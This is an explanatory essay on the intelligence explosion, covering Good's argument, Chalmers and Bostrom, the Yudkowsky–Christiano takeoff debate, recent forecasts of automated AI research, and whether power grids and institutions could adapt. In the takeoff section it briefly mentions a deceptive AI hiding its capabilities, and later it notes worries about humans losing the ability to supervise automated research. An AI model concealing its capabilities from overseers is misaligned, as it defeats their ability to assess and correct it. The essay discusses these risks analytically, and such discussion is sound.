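# The intelligence explosion, and whether rapid AI progress would overwhelm energy systems and institutions

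## What an intelligence explosion is, and what the wider claim adds

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) does the research that improves AI, so that progress keeps speeding up. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For decades it interested futurists and science fiction writers more than academics, but it now appears regularly in the news. For example, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) described a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to such an explosion.

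People who discuss an intelligence explosion often add a second claim, that power grids, labour markets and governments could not keep up with such fast progress. The argument for an explosion does not establish this second claim. For example, an explosion could happen without affecting the power grid, which can also run short of power for other reasons.

### Good's argument

By 1959, Good had written, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes, that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly" occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. People would then educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design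 a larger and much more economical one. By "explosive" development he meant development far faster than in any science before, a weaker standard than many later writers use. He guessed it would happen in 1978.

The version that most later authors quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
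2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Many quotations omit that condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

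In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spells out how the argument repeats. He argues that a machine smarter than any human can design a machine smarter than any that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, the second is smarter than the first, and the same reasoning applies to the second. This presupposes that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems, which some philosophers deny. If it can be, the early steps look sound. The problem is the step from "could design better machines" to "explosion", which is said to follow "unquestionably" but depends on at least three assumptions.

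One condition is that somebody uses the capacity. Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of inclination, or active prevention.

The argument also assumes that the gains do not shrink. Suppose the first machine beats its designers by 10 points on some scale, its successor adds 5 points, the next adds 2.5, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An endless sequence of improvements is therefore not enough for an explosion. Chalmers later called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

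*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as the central open problem and illustrates it with a nuclear pile. Each neutron can cause fissions that release more neutrons, on average *k* of them. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below one. Yudkowsky sketches three similar futures for AI. In a "fizzle", each round of self-improvement yields less than the last. In a "combustion", the return is slightly above one, and economic growth speeds up gradually as AI takes on more of the world's thinking. In an "explosion", the return is well above one and arrives quickly. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the pile is an illustration, not evidence that AI behaves like uranium.

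The pile also shows why delay matters as much as strength. The first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came late. With the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second if every neutron had come promptly.

The remaining assumption is that nothing else needed to improve AI runs short. A machine could be superb at designing AI and still have to wait for chips to test its designs on, for data, or for a human to do the part of the work it does badly.

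Good was less certain of an intelligence explosion than his wording suggests. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that none exists. A later critic, Thorstad (2024), grants for the sake of argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He points out that growth must not only start fast but stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude.

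### Four ideas under one name

Much confusion comes from using one phrase for different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out definitions that help. Its lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do.

A **feedback loop** exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Almost every technology has one. Engineers, for example, use computers to design the next computers. AI has long had such loops too, so evidence that AI helps with AI research shows that a loop exists, but not whether it is strong enough to speed up progress.

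**Recursive self-improvement** usually means that AI systems design and build better successors, which then do the same. There is no agreed definition. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people apply the term to any technology that helps improve itself, while Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses an older distinction between weak and strong forms. A weak self-improver gets better results from a fixed method of improvement, while a strong one gets better at improving. A claim that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore refer to engineers accepting code from a chatbot or to a laboratory with no human researchers.

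**Self-sustaining acceleration** is a stricter idea. The test is whether AI alone is enough to make progress speed up when everything from outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers and the stock of chips, is held fixed. Rapid progress does not pass this test while companies are also hiring researchers and buying chips. Steady doubling does not pass either, because capability that doubles every year grows at a constant rate, whereas the test requires each doubling to take less time than the last.

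Full automation of research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion either. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, progress will slow down even in a laboratory staffed entirely by machines. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation from "automatability", the point at which AI can make improvements as good as human researchers' at equal cost, and add that firms might keep employing people past that point. They also expect "growth spurts", in which acceleration lasts for a while and then stops. For instance, low-level code that runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

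**Capability reaches infinity in finite time** under certain growth equations, a property mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. In a simple version that Yudkowsky gave in 1996 and Chalmers quotes, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings have happened by then. Acceleration alone does not imply a singularity. If the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (twelve divided by the number of the doubling), growth speeds up forever, but computing speed is still finite at every date.

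Such a date is not a forecast, because a model no longer describes the world at the point where its equation gives infinity. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out a literal infinity, but thinks machines might still get far beyond human ability before they reach a physical limit.

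Most writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean growth in AI capability that keeps speeding up because AI does the research that improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues call something close to this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case.

### Fast progress and sudden progress

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years.

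Progress can be extremely fast without coming in a jump. The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines such a jump, or discontinuity, as a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a step in AI's capability or in its rate of improvement. A nuclear chain reaction is discontinuous because it either runs or does not. Guns, however, improved continuously. The early arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately, and muskets and rifles came later.

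The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to resemble guns in this respect. He argues that years before any AI can make the economy grow by 100%, less powerful AI will make it grow by perhaps 50%. For AI to resemble the bomb, there would have to be a threshold just below which systems stalled when they tried to design successors, and just above which they kept improving. Good's argument gives a condition under which growth would be very fast, but it doesn't establish such a threshold or describe how AI would progress before meeting that condition.

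If AI progress is continuous, people get more warning, but human-level AI can also arrive sooner because weaker systems are already speeding up the research.

### Three measures and two loops

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective compute | The computation that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms | Twice the computation with algorithms three times as efficient makes six times the effective compute |
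| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% | A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours |
| Capabilities index | One score per model, combined from many benchmarks (standard tests) | On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Software loop | AI improves algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays fixed | A model finds a way to train with half the computation, and its developer trains a stronger successor on the same chips |
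| Hardware loop | AI improves chip designs, or the production of chips, data centres and power plants | A model designs a faster chip, a factory makes it, and the next model trains on it |

Efficiency is an important part of effective compute. By a simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Multiplying efficiency by computation assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the gains have been larger for large training runs. A new method might therefore help little until there are enough chips to use it well.

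The other two measures are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon means that the task takes a person two hours, though the model may need only minutes. A point on the index does not correspond to any natural unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds the scale from test results, and Anthropic keeps its own version.

The two loops differ mainly in delay. A developer can try a new training method as soon as it has chips free, but it can't use a new chip until a factory has made it. Progress can also feed back through revenue, as better models earn more money, which buys more chips to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen inside a single company long before it shows up in national output.

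### The wider claim, link by link

Good saw social strain coming too. In 1962 he predicted unemployment, as efficient robots took over work, and overpopulation, as medicine eliminated disease. He thought the machines would have to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems their own existence caused. The modern claim is gloomier about the remedy, and it takes five links to get there:

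1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up sustains itself.
3. The gains leave the laboratory.
4. They raise the demand for electricity and the pace of social change.
5. Grids and institutions cannot adapt in time.

The first two links in the chain complete the intelligence explosion. The later links depend on economics, engineering and politics, and each can fail for its own reasons.

Gains may stay in the laboratory because they are narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at work whose results a computer can check, such as making algorithms more efficient, without getting much better at messier jobs that matter to the wider economy. A developer might also keep its best model to itself. Gains that do spread have no fixed effect on electricity use, because better algorithms cut the power each task needs but also encourage people to run more tasks by lowering their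 cost. Whether energy systems and institutions adapt "in time" depends on how fast they can change compared with the demands on them. A grid operator that needs five years to double its capacity can cope with demand that doubles in ten years, but not in two.

The links can also constrain one another. A power shortage would limit how many chips a developer can run. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration that is technically possible, so slow institutions might prevent the explosion rather than be overwhelmed by it.

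Suppose an intelligence explosion happens in software, on existing chips. A developer owns a data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and already runs it at full capacity. Its models halve the computation needed for training after six months, again four months later, and again three months after that. Each successor is much stronger than the last, but the data centre uses no more electricity. If the developer uses the models only for more AI research, employment does not change either. This probably would not last, because such results would make extra chips very attractive to investors. But any surge in electricity demand would then result from the decision to build more capacity, and could come only as fast as the construction.

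A power grid can be strained without an intelligence explosion. Suppose a region has 500 megawatts of spare generating capacity. Companies ask to connect five data centres of 300 megawatts each, three times what the region can supply, because more people want to use existing chatbots. New plants and lines will take six years. The interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid, grows longer, and regulators have to decide who goes first and who pays. Human researchers still do nearly all the AI research, and the models are improving no faster than they did the year before.

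## The case that an explosion is near and the world is unprepared

Good's argument depends on the assumption that improvements in AI will not become steadily harder to find. Philosophers looked for reasons to believe this in the nature of intelligence and design. More recent authors argue from things a laboratory can count, such as how many automated researchers its chips could run. Some also argue that governments and other institutions are unprepared, while others assume it.

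### The philosophical form

The central argument of Chalmers's 2010 paper has three premises. He uses "AI" to mean a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" to mean one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

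It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so a powerful enough computer could emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but people can't create superhuman intelligence by getting better at having children. Chalmers expects people to build AI by an "extendible" method, one that produces more intelligent systems as people improve it. Machine learning looks like such a method.

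The explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on the proportionality thesis. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Fifty such improvements multiply intelligence by about 117. Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing out that fairly small differences in ability between people, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to make large differences to what they can design. But Turing worked when computer science was new and much of it was still easy to discover. The comparison doesn't show that design stays equally easy after fifty improvements. Thorstad rejects this step in both Chalmers's argument and Bostrom's.

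Chalmers was also cautious about dates. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept all his premises and still reject every forecast below.

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), made the missing premise explicit as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of it. After that, effort grows as the system becomes more intelligent.

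Suppose effort is then proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which gives a finite-time singularity. If recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence doubles, intelligence rises by the same amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

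Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely, partly because a machine that learned to read well could quickly absorb everything people had written. Recalcitrance might therefore be low just as the machine neared human level. Today's models had read much of the internet long before they could do research, so that source of sudden gains has largely gone. The ratio is still useful because it shows what someone would have to measure.

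### Researchers that can be copied

The modern argument starts with the number of top AI researchers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer in *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. If a company had AI as good as these researchers, it could run thousands or millions of copies.

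*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent recent statement of the case, estimates that the computing power available to a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level in AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. If an expert-level model cost a hundred times more to run, each million would shrink to ten thousand, still a larger research staff than any developer has.

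A company that trains a better model can also replace every copy at once, whereas a new human researcher needs years of education. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this software loop could plausibly keep speeding up progress even if the amount of hardware stopped growing once AI could do all the research.

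AI companies say they aim to automate AI research. According to the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, OpenAI planned to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" and, a little over a year later, a fully automated research workforce.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has given the best-known estimate of how much work one automated researcher would do. In a November 2026 essay quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he says that AI already works at about ten times human speed. Because an automated researcher would also work nights and weekends, he concludes that each would do roughly 50 times as much in a calendar week as a human.

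The arithmetic behind the 50-fold figure is roughly right. A machine that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week, so at ten times the speed it does 42 times as much work. The multiple would reach 50 only if the person worked about 34 hours a week, and it would fall to 28 for a researcher who works 60.

These figures measure work, which is different from progress. Suppose a researcher spends five weeks of a ten-week project thinking and writing code, and the other five waiting for a model to train. Working 50 times faster would cut the thinking and coding to less than a day, but the project would still take just over five weeks, so it would finish only about twice as fast. Many copies could run projects side by side, but each project would need its own share of the chips. The 50-fold figure is therefore an upper limit on how much faster one researcher's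 project could go, unless the researcher also finds ways to learn more from smaller or shorter experiments.

### AI research as checkable mathematics

Speed matters much less if AI remains worse than people at research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI will not remain worse, drawing mostly on evidence from mathematics. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could solve hardly any high-school competition problems in 2024, and reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they began to solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and then one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. His source for the last result is OpenAI's own announcement.

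Patel attributes this to people being able to check the answers. He says that in any field where people can do this and a model can practise thousands of times, models started out behind most people and overtook the best in a few years. He thinks AI research is such a field. A researcher who changes a training method can measure whether the model has improved.

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI is learning to prove things, while there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and a long list of settled conjectures helps them only so far, whereas AI companies want methods that work and care little whether anyone understands why. Endless trial and error could therefore make for very productive AI research, even though it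 would make for poor mathematics.

He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that its main technique, attention, could help models handle long texts. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes it could have been invented two years earlier. If so, the field lacked someone to connect existing ideas and persist with them, which is what Patel thinks models do best.

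Another researcher, Cindy Wu, replied that someone has to define a good measure before a model can improve on it, and that defining such measures is most of the work of building general AI. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text withheld from its training data. Others could be how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity.

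Wu also doubted that AI could simply produce the data that training needs. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han tested part of this by comparing public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the data gains came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in any other subject. This supports Patel's case for early training, where the material is general text. It is weaker evidence about teaching a model to do a job such as accounting, where someone has to know what good work looks like.

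A larger difficulty is that some checks in AI research are far slower and more expensive than those in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof very quickly, but the only certain way to find out whether a method works on the largest models is to train one. Chan and colleagues warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at that scale, although they add that researchers already make useful predictions from very small ones.

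Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Progress equal to that between GPT-3 and GPT-6 would then fit into a single year. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. He admits that GPT-6 is still narrow and cannot do his video editing. But he expects narrow research to bring broad gains because learning methods carry over to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for instance, and it later proved good at producing images.

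### A century in a decade

Patel's argument is mostly about AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend it to technology as a whole and then to society. They expect AI to drive a century of technological development in less than a decade.

They start from how fast human and automated research effort grow. The total effort of human researchers rises by less than 5% a year. For AI, they multiply two trends as they stood in early 2025:

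- The cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, so the same chips could run ten times as many copies.
- The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

Together these make the "AI population" 25 times larger each year, an increase of 2,400%. That is 600 times the 4% growth they show for humans, which is why they claim that AI's research effort is growing more than 500 times faster.

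At first this growth makes almost no difference, because AI contributes so little of the total research effort, but it matters once AI contributes as much as humans do. Suppose each contributes one unit. A year later, humans contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has risen thirteenfold. Human effort alone, growing at 4% a year, would take about 65 years to rise that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold an underestimate, because it counts only extra copies and leaves out the chance that each copy also becomes smarter.

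This calculation measures effort, and thirteen times the effort need not bring thirteen times the discoveries. But the authors' argument requires only about a tenfold speed-up in technology, so it could hold even if much of the gain were lost, provided effort keeps growing at this rate. They don't expect the trends behind this growth to continue in full. They think the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop them. With further gains in efficiency, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year over the coming decade, compared with tenfold or more a year so far.

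Their conclusion does not depend on an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. A 25-fold increase every year is growth at a constant rate, and part of it comes from buying more chips. A self-sustaining software loop would make technological progress faster still, but progress could speed up enormously without one.

To explain why this would be hard to cope with, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, starting in 1925. The first Moon landing comes in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

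Technology would advance ten times faster, but people would not think or vote any faster. If everything sped up equally, history would turn out the same. The paper compares the mismatch to a century with the usual amount of technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Elections and court cases would also keep to their usual schedules while new weapons and industries arrived.

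MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI might help people decide much faster, but they give two reasons why people can't leave everything to it. Some problems, such as new biological weapons, may arrive before AI that is both highly capable and trustworthy. And some solutions only work if they are adopted in advance. For example, rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

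They also expect the speed-up to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science accelerating most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, accelerating less. They argue that fast progress would give people too little time for the trial and error by which institutions normally learn, though they don't claim it would be worse overall than slow progress.

### How policymakers hear the case

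Two widely read scenarios turned these arguments into stories with specific dates. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He also projected that a single computing cluster would draw 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than a fifth of US electricity production. He extrapolated that figure from the growth in spending on training, so it does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

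In *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a fictional company has 300,000 automated researchers by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human. They speed up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times, because the company lacks the chips to test more ideas. So even a scenario known for its speed assumes that a shortage of chips greatly slows progress, which Patel's weekly figure leaves out. Transformer points out that the story also depends on the company hiding its strongest models from the public.

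Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, discussed both superintelligence and electricity in testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in April 2025. He said data centres would probably need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. He argued that the United States had to supply energy quickly to stay ahead of China, which is a different claim from saying that an intelligence explosion would overwhelm the grid.

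Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a narrower forecast in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026). He gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model would be able to train its own successor without human help, and a 30% chance for 2027. He based this on the combined results of many tests. On one, which requires a system to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On another, models had to make a small training program run faster, and their average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach four times.

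Clark thinks most AI research is the unglamorous work of making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI can increasingly do. His main doubt was whether AI could be creative. When mathematicians pointed a model at about 700 Erdős problems, it produced 13 solutions, and they found only one interesting. The results Patel describes came later in the year and weaken that doubt, at least for well-defined problems. Clark also says if nothing of the kind has happened by the end of 2028, current methods probably have a fundamental flaw.

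He says less about why the process would accelerate once AI could build its successor, and on society he mostly expresses unease, saying he is "not sure society is ready". His most concrete worry is that small errors in making AI safe would compound. A method that preserves safety with 99.9% accuracy in each generation would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared on 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* notes that they write for themselves and not for their employers. Even so, it is unusual for senior people at two leading companies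 to warn governments about what those companies are trying to build.

Their most quoted estimate is that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research and the returns to research stayed as high as past data suggest. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The estimate assumes that no other bottleneck appears. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that productivity gains so far have not reached the level needed to start an explosion.

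They argue more carefully than most that society could not keep up. In their view, the danger depends on whether AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. Both sides could move at the speed of AI in computer security, but in biology the defence would be slower, because a virus copies and spreads itself while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. They also fear that humans who no longer do the research will lose the skill to supervise it, and that whoever leads could gain enough power to escape the usual checks.

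Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the effects might be milder. AI might surpass people in a few fields long before it does in general, which would give society more time. Experiments and supply chains would still be slow, and AI could also speed up safety research. They recommend acting early anyway, because laws and safeguards can take years to set up. The summary for policymakers suggests placing auditors inside the companies and setting a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities.

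Dong Jing (2026), in a report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, says Hinton wrote on X on 3 October that the idea of an explosion is old, but that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to believe it may happen soon. Many researchers already took the mechanism seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that, once AI does most research and development, a feedback loop would make technology progress more than ten times faster within five years. The institute campaigns on AI risk. The survey result is about what would follow such automation and is not a forecast of when it will come.

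Company leaders have gone further in public. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", although humans still chose the research goals and checked the results. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, says that democracies, economies and legal systems were not built to absorb AI at this rate. He may be right, but he gives no reasons in the quotation, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse and the September paper do.

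Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments above concern only the first two of the five links in the wider claim. The later authors cover more of the links, but unevenly. A dash means that the link is not part of the author's argument.

| Author | AI speeds up AI research | The speed-up sustains itself | The gains leave the laboratory | Electricity demand and social change rise | Grids and institutions cannot adapt in time |
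| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner | Argues | Argues | Argues | Argues, including for electricity | Argues that governments are late to react |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Argue | Do not need it | Argue | Argue for social change; treat power as a limit on AI | Argue for institutions |
| Schmidt | Assumes | Assumes | Assumes | Argues for electricity | Warns that supply must grow quickly |
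| Clark | Argues | Mostly assumes | Argues briefly | Argues briefly for social change | Suspects it of society |
| Chan and colleagues | Argue | Argue that it is possible | Treat as likely | Argue for social change | Argue for institutions |
| Patel | Argues | Argues | Argues that better learning methods carry over | – | – |

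## The case that AI research will speed up without exploding

Many people who doubt an intelligence explosion accept that AI speeds up AI research but deny that the speed-up sustains itself. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives one version of this view. It predicts that models will become central to their own development, but that friction will reduce every gain, and that adding chips and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) will bring more waste and repetition. The essay still predicts that AI will destabilise society within a few years, but with progress closer to linear than exponential.

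### Gradual or sudden

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on how fast AI would take off. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades and each invention gave others something to build on. If AI develops like this, no single project can get far ahead, because its rivals build on the same inventions. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own work would make it superintelligent in a few hours to a few years. Whoever had the first such system could then get far ahead of everyone else.

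Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of human brains, which looks unlikely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain emulation. Paul Christiano defended the gradual view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, arguing that if people can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version last year. He expected weaker AI to speed up the economy first, so he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It currently takes about 25 years to double.

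The history of games mostly supports him. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes evidence from the researcher Katja Grace that chess programs took about fifty years to progress from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs also improved gradually until AlphaGo made a large leap. Yudkowsky had argued that AI might pass from ordinary human ability to Einstein's almost at once, because the difference between two people is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. In mathematics, the rise that Patel describes took about three years, which is much faster than in chess but slower than the jump Yudkowsky thought possible.

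Yudkowsky had several answers to Christiano. Progress can surprise people and still look smooth in hindsight, once they know what to measure. Regulators might keep imperfect AI off the market, so little of its progress would show up in economic output, and a deceptive AI might hide how capable it was. Yudkowsky also thought that big advances often come from finding a missing ingredient. The Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly, rather than enlarging one that almost flew. His main example was evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only humans developed mathematics and spaceships.

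Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it could go millions of years without making a simple change that would have made them much better at it. But AI companies are always trying to make their systems more useful, and would quickly adopt an easy change that made a product ten times better. This is a good answer to the evolutionary example. Yudkowsky accepted that this difference matters, but not that it makes gradual progress the most likely outcome.

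Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about self-improvement. Yudkowsky had asked whether minds that think a million times faster than people would still need 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip. Dividing 18 months by a million gives 47 seconds, although factories and experiments would limit the pace long before it got that fast. Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. But he agreed that the process leads to runaway growth, and he gave about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, so his argument is about how much warning people will get. To show that there will be no explosion at all, someone has to argue that improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

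### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad makes this argument in its most general form. He gives five reasons to doubt that the intelligence of machines will keep growing at an accelerating rate:

1. **The claim needs unusually strong evidence.** Even very fast steady growth would be too slow for most versions of the hypothesis. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model of Bostrom's, it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.
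2. **Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy ones go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount after inflation led to less than one.
3. **Bottlenecks hold back the whole process.** If progress needs several things at once, the one that is hardest to improve sets the pace.
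4. **Physical resources are limited.** Computing needs energy and materials, for example, and transistors cannot keep shrinking forever.
5. **Intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it.** Doubling every two years for half a century multiplies hardware capacity by about 33 million. It is hard to say what it would mean for AI to have become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad objects to Chalmers and Bostrom for the same reasons. He argues that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person does not address the problem that ideas become harder to find, and that Bostrom describes ways AI could turn out to be easy to improve without giving enough reason to expect any of them.

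Thorstad is right that neither philosopher establishes sustained growth, but his second reason is weaker than it looks. One of his main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. But over those 43 years, the doubling multiplied hardware capacity by about three million. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, the amount of research would have grown much faster than its difficulty, and progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find.

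The weak point in this reply is the assumption that doubling capacity doubles research, which Thorstad's third and fifth reasons give grounds to doubt. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on how the growth in computing power compares with the fall in research productivity, not on either alone. Economists have tried to estimate how the two compare. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself.

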